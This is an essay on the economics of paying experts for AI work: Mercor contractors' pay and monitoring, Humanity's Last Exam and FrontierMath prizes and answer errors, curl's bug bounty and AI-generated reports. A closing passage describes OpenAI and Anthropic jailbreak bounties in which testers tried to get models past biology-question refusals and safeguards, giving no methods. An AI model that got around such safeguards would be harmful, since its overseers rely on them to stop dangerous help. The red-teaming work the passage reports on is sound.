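The pay rates that make headlines are very high. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to Bloomberg figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Typical offers are lower and vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* calculates each platform's median hourly rate from advertisements on its public job board. The figures below cover 7 November to 4 December 2026.

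| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |
| Red-teaming and AI safety (only jobs open to US residents) | $150 (AfterQuery) | $50 (Mercor) | 3 |

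Pay differs between platforms partly because several hire mainly in poorer countries. But large gaps remain among jobs open to US residents. In a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. For law, medicine and finance together, median advertised pay is $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The jobs may also differ in difficulty and required seniority.

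These advertised hourly rates don't show how much people earn, because the advertisements leave out how many hours of work there will be. Getting a job is also uncertain; Katya applied for dozens and got three.

A doctor paid $180 an hour, the highest median for medicine, would earn $180,000 if she worked 20 hours a week for 50 weeks. If she instead got three projects in a year, each with six weeks of paid work before it paused or ended, and averaged 15 hours a week because tasks ran short, she would work 270 paid hours and earn $48,600. That is about what a full-time job pays at $24 an hour. If she also spent 30 unpaid hours on applications and interviews, her real rate would fall to $162 an hour. If a developer cancelled one of the three projects before it started, she would earn $32,400.

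She would have plenty of spare time, but she might find it hard to use it for other paid work. Several of the people Dzieza interviewed dropped whatever they were doing when new tasks appeared, because other workers would finish the tasks within hours. As independent contractors, they also had no right to paid leave, health insurance or unemployment benefits from the platform.

Whether that matters depends on who is doing the work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a mixed workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates and full-time employees who want extra income. For a hospital doctor, $48,600 on top of a salary is excellent money. Her hospital job also maintains her skills, but a screenwriter who has lost her regular work has no other job to keep her in practice.

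### The end of Musen

Musen was a Mercor project for Meta in which workers tagged the content of Instagram and Facebook videos. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, which cites a Business Insider report, about 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, and managers had told them that Meta had extended it to the end of 2025. On 11 November, Mercor told them the project was ending because of changes in scope. Workers soon received an invitation to a new project called Nova, which paid $16 an hour, compared with $21 for Musen.

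Ngo, drawing on Business Insider and Forbes, reports that a contractor who moved to Nova found the tasks nearly identical. Mercor had emailed workers that the move would bring steadier earnings and more consistent work. Foody replied that the job descriptions had called Musen temporary, and a spokeswoman called the workers' claims inaccurate.

Steadier hours could have made up for the pay cut, but a worker would have needed 31% more hours on Nova, at $16 an hour, to earn what she had earned on Musen at $21. It is unclear whether workers got the extra hours. Dzieza reports that when Nova began, Mercor had removed the help channels and team leaders, and thousands of people did not know whether to start work. The new rate was also below the minimum wage in California and some other states, though people there who were already on the project could continue.

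The contractors had spent time learning Meta's instructions, and that knowledge was of little use to anyone else. This gave Mercor a mild form of the hold-up power that a buyer has over a supplier who has already invested. Mercor's current rule that rates stay fixed during a project would not have protected the contractors, because Musen had ended and Nova was formally a different project.

Musen is weak evidence about pay for doctors or virologists, because most people could tag a video with a little training. But Katya's rate also fell, and her rubric-writing needed more skill. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to said that demands had risen while pay and the time allowed per task had shrunk. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the pattern may be less common among Mercor's workers as a whole.

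### The data breach

In March 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The compromised versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports, citing court filings and the hackers' claims, that about four terabytes of data leaked. The data included interview recordings and identity documents, and may have included the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

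Developers also worried that, because Mercor works for several competing AI companies at once, its files might show rivals how each of them selects and labels training data. Wired first reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and the pause was still in force in July, according to 茄子. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going.

Mercor coped well, as its half-year revenue still exceeded that of all 2025 and its valuation doubled in November. A contractor on a Meta project, however, had no other customers unless another project accepted her. Under Mercor's rules, a pause means zero hours whatever its cause. Faulty software caused this one, which was unrelated to the quality of her work or the need for it.

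### A few large buyers

Dzieza reports that about half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, under contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Each can therefore disrupt thousands of people's work by changing its plans. These companies also shop around between platforms and reveal little about what they will want next. A senior employee at one data company told Dzieza that the company makes no real promises to workers because its customers don't commit to anything either.

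Economists have a simple formula for how buyer power lowers pay. If a buyer sets one wage for everybody and wants to make as much profit as it can, it will pay

wage = value of the work × e / (1 + e)

where e is the percentage of workers the buyer would lose by cutting pay by 1%. If e is 10, workers get 91% of what their work is worth to the buyer. At 2 they get only 67%, because few of them would leave over a pay cut.

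Several features of this market probably keep e low. Confidentiality agreements stop workers from naming the customer or describing their work, so they can't easily prove their experience to a rival platform. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that this secrecy gives the developers their power over prices. Platforms also recruit far more people than they need, since AI interviews cost little and they don't pay idle contractors. Thousands of people still joined Nova after a 24% pay cut.

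It is less clear that the developers are squeezing the platforms. Mercor's gross margin rose by about six percentage points, whereas a squeeze should have lowered it. Part of the rise may reflect a shift towards products that need fewer hours of human work, but the increase suggests that the experts have borne more of the pressure than Mercor has.

Experts with good alternatives have more bargaining power. A civil rights attorney can refuse a low offer and go back to her clients, which helps explain the $400. Buyers will therefore gain power in any profession where AI reduces ordinary demand. When a law firm stops hiring, its former associates have fewer alternatives, and a platform can offer them less. Pay would rise again only after enough people had retired or moved to other work, and by then it might take a decade to train replacements. For a while, low fees could suggest a surplus of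 experts even though the profession had stopped producing new ones.

The economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that whole professions risk a race to the bottom if each worker sells her data before somebody else can undercut her. He suggests organisations like unions that would own the data collectively and bargain over its price. They would also ease the "Codifier's Curse", because no expert can protect her profession by refusing the work on her own. But they would be hard to set up when platforms can recruit in another country.

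### Careful work against the clock

The monitoring software, called Insightful, records when contractors are working and takes screenshots. Mercor reviews the hours each week and may deduct time that shows no activity. It does not pay for hours that the software fails to record, or for unapproved hours above the weekly limit.

Platforms charge developers for human judgement, so they need some way to check on contractors at home, who could leave the timer running or have a chatbot do the work. But activity on a screen is a poor measure of thought. A pharmacologist may type nothing while spending five minutes considering whether two drugs interact. One contractor told Dzieza that after a few minutes without typing, the software prompted him to say whether he had been working.

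The pressure can lead to the cheating that the software is meant to prevent. A retail expert's time limit for finding a task that a model would fail fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a question they couldn't answer, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The developer was paying for an expert's idea of where its model was weak but received a chatbot's, which is likely to miss the same faults.

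Other contractors hid how long the work took. One read his instructions with the timer off and finished slow tasks for free, because he had seen people disappear after admitting they had gone over the target time. This lowered his real hourly pay and misled the platform about how long careful work takes, so the next target may be just as tight.

By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months. They had also brought similar suits against Surge AI and Scale AI, and Scale AI was settling. The suits allege that the companies control workers so closely that the workers should count as employees. Both sides can cite Mercor's rules, since the company tracks and limits contractors' hours but usually lets them choose when to work. After the data breach, at least one more class action followed, this time over stolen personal information.

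If the workers won, they could gain overtime pay and a minimum wage. A platform that had to pay for idle time would also have a reason to recruit fewer people and give each steadier work. That would help those who stayed, though occasional contributors such as hospital doctors might find it harder to join.

### The case for the platforms

Mercor tells its critics that it offers project work, which can pause or end at any time. Its spokeswoman told Dzieza that many of the complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. This is a fair answer for people who already have a full-time job. Some people without one also do well, including a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

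The total paid to experts is growing quickly. Mercor was paying out more than $1.5 million a day in late 2025, according to Slashdot's summary of the Bloomberg report. The figures for the first half of 2026 imply about $2.3 million a day. This money reached tens of thousands of professionals within three years without the need for a government programme for AI oversight.

Demand may also become steadier as it spreads. Foody argues that every job will need its own AI agent and every company will need experts to test those agents against its own systems and standards. Jai Das, whose firm invested in Mercor, also told Riley that he expects businesses to join AI developers as buyers. In its fundraising material, Mercor has named Citi and two other financial companies as customers. It is planning an office in Asia and looking for customers among Chinese developers, according to The Information's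 *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

A hundred medium-sized customers would be much less likely to stop buying in the same month than six large ones. Mercor forecasts that AI startups and large businesses will bring in more revenue than the model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share will fall below a third by 2030. Mercor made these forecasts for investors, and model makers still accounted for 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

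The same forecasts are less encouraging about contractors' pay. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 56%, no more than 44 cents of each dollar of revenue could go to contractors, compared with about 67 cents now. Revenue would have to grow by half to keep their total pay at its current level. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds imitation office software for AI agents to practise in. Some researchers think such environments could replace part of the human feedback.

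### Oversight or capability

Most of this spending seems to go toward making models more capable. Mercor pays professionals to help AI do for free "what junior employees do now", according to two journalists quoted in Axios' *New gig alert* (2025). Former investment bankers have reportedly trained OpenAI's models to do entry-level work on Wall Street. For some Mercor projects, teams of consultants or lawyers invent a company and write a hundred or more of its documents. Other workers then look for tasks in that setting that a model fails, and write rubrics for them.

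The same work can serve oversight. A rubric that penalises a model for recommending a dangerous dose makes it more useful to a hospital and less likely to hurt a patient. Searching for questions that a model gets wrong resembles red-teaming. Contrary Research, which writes about startups for investors, lists evaluation among Mercor's services, alongside several kinds of training. Mercor's reported accounts break down revenue by type of customer, not purpose, so they do not show how much of it is for safety work.

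Mercor's research gives an idea of its priorities. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, a Mercor paper, compares 29 public tests of AI agents with a list of American occupations. It found that 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions, including only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. More healthcare tests would help overseers as well as developers. But the map is about whether AI can do people's jobs, so it has no obvious place for a test of whether a model will help someone make a weapon.

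Platforms advertise work in red-teaming and AI safety. For jobs open to US residents, the median rate is $90 an hour, the same as for mathematics and science, but Mercor's own median for safety work is $50.

The developer that orders the work owns it, whatever its purpose. A chemist who discovers that a model gives dangerous advice can report it through the project, but she may not know whose model it is, and her contract forbids her from telling anyone else what she found. A hospital or regulator benefits from her discovery only if the developer acts on it or publishes it.

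### Training new experts

Platforms hire people for what they already know. Mercor offers a "Rubrics Bootcamp" that presumably teaches experts, such as lawyers, to write good rubrics. Most people finish it in three to five hours, which is too little time to learn a profession like law.

Juniors could in principle learn from having their work reviewed, as they do at the drug information centre in Hannover, but a senior physician there discusses each draft with its author, while at Mercor a task goes to reviewers the author may never meet. Not every task gets individual feedback, and people who complete a work trial get none. Work on invented companies might be better practice, because teams of professionals have to produce the documents a real project would require. But the teams can't see how their decisions would have turned out, because the companies aren't real.

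Contractors also find it hard to turn the work into a career. They are allowed to describe it on a résumé only in general terms, and Mercor will not convert a contract into a permanent job. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he had written three or four rubrics a week for about a year, until the models could answer almost anything he asked and he was lucky to finish one a week. When the project ended in late 2025, he looked for other work on the platforms and found requests for doctors, human-resources managers and teachers, and he was still unemployed five months later.

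## Paying experts to write test questions: Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Platforms like Mercor mostly sell experts' time, but test organisers can also pay for finished questions. Humanity's Last Exam got its questions from an open contest with cash prizes, while FrontierMath, a mathematics test, got its problems from invited mathematicians. Both groups of organisers wanted very hard questions with answers that a machine could mark.

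### An open contest

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI ran the contest in late 2024, when leading models were already scoring above 90% on some older tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question made it into the exam could also become a co-author of the paper.

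The submission system tested each question on several leading models before any person read it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and suggested improvements to its author. In a second round, organisers and reviewers picked the best questions. After publication, the organisers paid people to report errors, removed questions that a web search could answer, and replaced some of them with questions from a reserve. Scale AI announced the final set of 2,500 questions in April 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions had contributed.

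### Two hours' pay for an accepted question

The table shows the prize pool divided by the number of questions at each stage, and how much working time that would buy at $100 an hour, the rate Canvas Medical used for its clinicians.

| Stage | Number | Prize money for each | Time this buys at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 70,000 | $7 | 4 minutes |
| Questions sent to reviewers | 13,000 | $38 | 23 minutes |
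| Questions in the final exam | 2,500 | $200 | 2 hours |

These are averages, and most people received no money. Only 550 questions won prize money, so at least 78% of the questions in the exam earned their writers co-authorship of the paper but no money.

Suppose a pharmacologist spends four hours writing a question, checking the answer and replying to reviewers. A question that the models get wrong earns $38 on average, so she would make less than $10 an hour. She could have earned $180 an hour on the best-paying platform for medicine. She can reduce the loss by testing rough drafts on the models and polishing only those they get wrong, but then she is looking for whatever confuses a model, which may not be what matters in pharmacology.

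Humanity's Last Exam was very cheap for its organisers. In the first half of 2026, Mercor paid its contractors about as much every five hours as the exam's entire prize pool.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, used human experts and its own software to check the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. About 29% of the questions had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

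One question asked how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the American pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring the contents of an ampule to be used immediately. A model that gave this safer answer would have been marked wrong. Another question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, of which laboratories have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that the question was trivia and that oganesson is probably a solid.

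Phan and colleagues accept that there is a problem but dispute FutureHouse's rate of 29%. They had asked students at leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, and estimated from the results that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the answers across the exam. After FutureHouse's audit, they arranged another review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found 18% disagreement. That rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which they consider close to FutureHouse's method. Most of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore seems to come from how many experts have to object.

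They also point out, correctly, that doctors often disagree about complex cases. But a question on which doctors disagree is a poor test question, even if nobody can prove its answer wrong. 18% is also a lot when the leading models have similar scores. On the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard compiled independently by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the top three entries in August 2026 were within 1.1 percentage points of one another.

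### How beating the models selects for errors

FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail. A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong, and the submission system could not distinguish between the two.

Let w be the share of submitted questions with a wrong official answer, and let a be the share of sound questions that the models get right. If the models never happen to give the same wrong answer, every faulty question gets through, along with the sound ones that the models miss. The share of faulty questions among those that get through is

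w / (w + (1 − w) × (1 − a))

About 19 in 100 attempts got through in the contest. If five in every 100 attempts had a wrong official answer, about 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers were faulty. The 5% is an assumption, and some of the attempts were probably revised versions of the same question. Better models raise that share. If they could answer 95% of the sound questions, just over half of the questions that got through would be faulty.

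The reviewers then had to remove the faulty questions, but the organisers did not require them to verify a question writer's full reasoning if it would take more than five minutes. In that time a reviewer can see whether a question is clear and has a single answer, but can seldom tell whether the official answer is right if the question is meant to take a specialist hours. At $100 an hour, paying a second expert to spend an hour solving each of the 13,000 questions without seeing the official answer would have cost $1.3 million. Doing the same for only the final 2,500 would have cost $250,000, half the prize pool.

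Paying for questions that defeat models is less risky when anybody can check the answer. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts released in November 2026, tests whether models get simple, everyday questions right every time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the exam came with a three-week public contest and $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the best models still fail. Someone should soon catch a wrong official answer, but the contest also has little need for domain experts.

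### How long the exam stayed hard

When Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, models got fewer than 10% of the questions right, according to Scale AI. By August 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 55.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Errors in the official answers matter more as scores rise. A model that scores 8% still has plenty of room to improve on the sound questions. But if about 18% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 82%, and past some point a higher score might mean that a model had learned the mistakes.

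Phan and colleagues have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis says they made it by cleaning the original questions with help from research communities. Some of the 1,500 questions left out may have been correct. Dividing the prize pool among only the refined questions gives $500 per question. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on the refined set in October 2026, so it may not stay hard for long either. Phan and colleagues also started HLE-Rolling, which they update over time.

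The original exam was a useful measure for about two years. That is good value for $500,000, but it does not give the contributors steady work. Each new test has to be harder than the last, so fewer people can write questions for it. The linguist who wrote rubrics for a platform had the same problem.

Machines can also write some of the questions. *EternalMath* (2026) turns theorems into problem templates and uses software to compute and check the answers, so people only have to audit. The paper contrasts this with Humanity's Last Exam, which took $500,000 and nearly 1,000 experts. The method would not work for a question about opened ampules, because software cannot compute the answer from a theorem.

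### Mathematicians by invitation

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, launched FrontierMath in late 2024. More than 70 mathematicians wrote problems for it at Epoch's invitation, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models. By March 2025, FrontierMath had about 300 problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level.

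In May 2025 Epoch flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write a harder set of problems, called Tier 4. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by one of the thirty, each problem was supposed to be one that a professional mathematician would work on or give to an advanced postdoc. The answer had to be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more, which a model is very unlikely to guess and software can mark instantly. Some of the problems are so specialised that mathematicians from other fields cannot understand the question.

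Lyndie Chiou reported in *Scientific American* in 2025 that a mathematician at the Berkeley meeting would receive $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, could not solve. FrontierMath's commission therefore included a prize for defeating a model, as Humanity's Last Exam did, but the odds and the sums were very different. The thirty invited people were competing against a model rather than against each other, and $7,500 pays for 75 hours at $100 an hour, enough time for some research.

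### What OpenAI paid for and could see

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, as *Thinking Machines* recounts. Epoch held back 50 problems to test models independently. The arrangement became controversial because OpenAI had announced an unusually high FrontierMath score for its o3 model in December 2024, when other models were solving about 2% of the problems. Critics said that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role and that its access might have contaminated the result.

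Epoch and OpenAI replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody outside the two organisations could check whether OpenAI kept to the agreement. Even if it did, OpenAI could run the test in private whenever it liked and see which of its training methods raised the score, which its rivals could not do.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch explained on the online forum LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work, and had not named the company. He said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors, most of whom had done the work by then.

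If a mathematician does not know which company will own the problem she sells, she cannot decide whether she wants to help that company, and she cannot ask for a higher fee if it is rich. Contractors on Mercor face the same secrecy, but FrontierMath's reputation depended on outsiders believing it was independent.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Disclosure doesn't seem to have driven mathematicians away, since the thirty went to Berkeley about five months after the funding became public.

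### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath also had many errors, though it should have had fewer if low pay and hurried reviews were the main cause of those in Humanity's Last Exam. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked them, Epoch released a second version in June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

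This rate is not directly comparable with the 18% for Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch reviewed the whole set and counted every problem it had to fix, whereas the exam's makers reviewed a sample and counted disagreements about answers. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that commissioning questions makes them more accurate. The reward for defeating o4-mini was not clearly to blame either, because Epoch corrected or removed 38% of the Tier 4 problems and 43% of the easier ones. Very hard questions seem prone to errors however the organisers pay for them, because few people can check the answers and those people are busy.

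The errors also made AI systems look weaker than they were, so an overseer who trusted the scores would have underestimated them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports a blind test in which an AI system of that name solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 48%, about a month before Epoch published its corrections. If the system could not have been marked right on any of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, it would have solved around three-quarters of the roughly 30 sound ones. This is an upper estimate, because some of the faults may have been minor.

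Epoch repaired more than nine in ten of the faulty problems, so the mathematicians' ideas were mostly good despite errors in the details. Paying authors or reviewers a second fee to recheck their work after a year might have been a better use of money than collecting more problems.

Epoch AI based another test on questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and this one needed no answer key. It uses 68 open problems stated in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. Volunteers and researchers on an existing Google project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean, and AI translated the other 18. An expert still has to check that each Lean version matches the original problem, and Epoch admits that its own staff are not Lean experts. But this kind of test needs far fewer hours from mathematicians than FrontierMath did.

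### What economists know about prizes

Prizes have a longer record in farm machinery. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, by Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, studies awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered at its annual shows from 1839 to 1939. The Society tested inventions in competitive trials and gave medals and money, worth over £1 million in total at recent prices. The paper counts the entries and matches the awards to patent records.

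If a society offers prizes in fields where inventors are already busy, the prizes can appear to cause activity that would have happened anyway. For part of the period, however, the Society chose its prize categories by strict rotation, whether or not a field was fashionable. Brunt and colleagues found that prizes attracted many more entries and also led to more patents, especially under the rotation, and that medals had a larger effect than money. They could not explain the increase by inventors moving over from other work.

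The result about medals helps explain why nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam for such low pay, since co-authorship is a kind of medal for an academic. But a Victorian manufacturer could advertise his gold medal and sell more ploughs, and those sales paid for his workshop between shows. An expert has no second market for a test question, because once the expert publishes it, models can learn the answer and the question loses its value as a test.

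Prizes can also miss the people with the most valuable knowledge. Khan's *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand awards made by England's Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850. For a time the Society refused prizes for patented inventions, so inventors with something valuable to sell usually chose a patent instead. A civil rights attorney who can get $400 an hour from a recruiter has a similar reason to ignore a contest that pays an average of $200 per accepted question.

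In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) used data on 9,661 software contests to study how many people a contest should admit. They found that adding entrants has two opposing effects. Each entrant is less likely to win and so puts in less effort, but someone is more likely to find an exceptional solution. The first effect dominated when it was fairly clear how to solve the problem, and the second when it was not.

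Suppose each entrant has a 1% chance of an exceptional idea. The chance that at least one entrant has such an idea is 10% with ten entrants and 63% with a hundred. But if the entrants are equally good, a $5,000 prize is worth $500 to each of ten people and only $50 to each of a hundred.

A client who needs a single brilliant algorithm can discard the other 99 entries, however little effort went into them. An exam needs thousands of questions, and its quality depends on their average accuracy. A large contest therefore helped the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam less than it would help a software client, and low effort from entrants hurt them more. The best experts may not reduce their effort in a large contest. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier theory and shows that strong entrants may work harder when more people join, because they expect to need a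 better entry to win. This result comes from one mathematical model of contests and does not apply to the average entrant.

### Who pays between contests

Karim Lakhani, one of the researchers who studied the software contests, told Xconomy (2009) that most entrants in such competitions spend far more than they can win back. They also compete for status, fun and the chance to learn from rivals. This makes a contest efficient for the client, because the entrants bear most of its cost, but they can do so only if they have another source of income.

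Universities mostly supported the experts who wrote these two tests. The contributors to Humanity's Last Exam were mainly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, and professors and postdocs wrote FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems. The $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam would have employed five specialists for a year at $100,000 each. Shared among nearly 1,000 contributors, it came to about $500 each. The pool did not fund doctoral places or clinical training, and a doctor who had stopped seeing patients could not have lived on a share of that size.

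Large, regular prizes might do more. The Royal Agricultural Society held its shows for a century, so a manufacturer who lost one year could improve his machine and return. An annual contest that announced its fields years ahead could give a university department a reason to keep a toxicologist on its staff, although the department would be gambling on winning. No AI test has offered such a predictable contest. The exam's organisers announced a prize pool and a deadline, spent the money and then began fixing the questions.

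The arrangement works as long as universities keep training and employing people who can write such questions. In mathematics, AI companies have started to hire those people away. *Calabi-Yau at 50* mentions a prominent mathematician who was among the first of his standing to leave for a private AI company, and reports that many others followed in 2026. They will presumably earn more than any prize would have paid them, but they will no longer train students or write tests as outsiders.

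## Paying per flaw found: bug bounties and the cost of rare errors

A bug bounty stays open, unlike a contest for test questions, which ends once the organisers have enough. Software companies have long paid bounties for security flaws, and AI companies have borrowed the idea to test their models. But AI has made it almost effortless to write a plausible report of a flaw. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, saw early how such reports affect a bounty.

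### curl stops paying

Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain curl. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads the small team that checks every report of a security flaw. When he announced the end of curl's bug bounty in January 2026, he wrote that it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019, or about $1,150 each. The share of reports that described a real flaw fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

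At those rates, senders earned less than $60 per report on average. That was too little for days of reading source code but good money for a few minutes with a chatbot. Senders lost nothing if a report was false, while the maintainers had to work out why it was wrong. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* quotes Stenberg's complaint about "never-ending slop" that took real effort to disprove.

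According to LWN, the maintainers tried milder remedies first. They required reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. They banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough, and the bounty closed for good on 1 February 2026.

### More reports without the reward

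Reports almost stopped for a few weeks, as Stenberg noted in *curl security moves again* (2026). The project had also moved its reporting to the code-sharing site GitHub, so the end of rewards may not have been the only cause. On 1 March it returned to HackerOne, the platform that had hosted the bounty, but still paid no rewards. By late April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and the share that described a real vulnerability had recovered to 15 or 16%. Nearly all the reporters used AI.

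Removing the money may not explain why the bad reports went away, because AI tools improved over the same months and maintainers of 27 other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Figures from platforms that do pay are mixed. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or poor, according to Computing. HackerOne had a better rate of valid reports than curl. It received 46,947 submissions that month, 76% more than a year earlier, and about a quarter were valid, according to company figures in The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*.

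Clearly, curl did not need to pay people to get reports. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty paid for in all the time it ran. People may send reports for the public credit or to advertise an AI tool.

The project lacked people to judge the reports. In May, when more than one a day was arriving, Stenberg described the work in a post collected with *curl summer of bliss* (2026). For each report he had to verify the claim, decide how serious it was, write a fix, find out when the flaw had entered the code and draft a public notice. The bounty had never paid for any of this work. He already worked about 50 hours a week before the reports surged, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

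In July, curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Customers with paid support contracts could still reach the team, so any company that depended on curl could have bought the same access. According to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026), none did. He takes this to mean that commercial users were not worried. It may also mean that each company expected someone else to pay, just as AI developers expect others to pay for training experts.

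The pause helped the maintainers recover but did not reduce the inflow for long. Since 26 October they have handled minor flaws in public, so outsiders can share the work. They accept that attackers will also see these flaws a little earlier.

A trial of a scanner from Anthropic illustrates how much judgement the work needs. In November the scanner produced 45 reports of vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. The fix suggested in one of the rejected reports would have introduced the weakness it described. Yet an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had earlier found the first flaw since 2023 that the maintainers rated as high severity. The maintainers therefore cannot ignore the scanner's reports or trust them without review.

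### Other bounties change their terms

The Internet Bug Bounty, funded by donations from software companies, paid for repairs as well as discoveries. It gave 80% of each reward to the first person to report a flaw and 20% to the project that fixed it, and it paid only after the project had published the fix. Even so, HackerOne (2026), which runs the programme, stopped taking submissions on 27 March because AI was helping people find flaws faster than volunteers could repair them. The programme was still paused in June.

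The pool was small, given that it covered many of the internet's most widely used programs. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* puts its total payments at more than $1.5 million since 2012, or a little over $100,000 a year on average. The projects' 20% share would have been about $20,000 a year, split among all of them. Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, had no other money for rewards and stopped paying too, according to its announcement, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

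GitHub kept its bounty but cut public rewards by at least half from 27 July, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw now earns a public reporter $10,000, down from $20,000 to $30,000 or more, while researchers in an invitation-only tier get at least $30,000. GitHub (2026) pays $250 for a minor flaw and wants the public programme to be a route into the better-paid tier. It also asks public reporters for a track record on HackerOne.

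This should reduce careless reports, but it also makes it harder for beginners to get started. A student with no credentials could once earn $20,000 by finding one serious flaw, which made bounties an unusually open way into a profession. That student now has to build a record elsewhere first, while other programmes are closing.

### Bounties for faults in AI models

AI companies mostly offer large rewards for rare successes and choose who may compete. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could use a single method to get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten biology questions it should refuse. The first team to get all ten answers using several methods could earn $10,000. Applicants needed OpenAI's approval and had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering what they tried and found.

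Anthropic let the public test a new safeguard for about a week in February 2025. It reported that 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the test, and it paid only four of them, a total of $55,000. That averages about $15 an hour across all participants, well below the $50 median that Mercor advertises for safety work. In an earlier invitation-only round with a top reward of $15,000, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours and nobody found a method that worked on every question.

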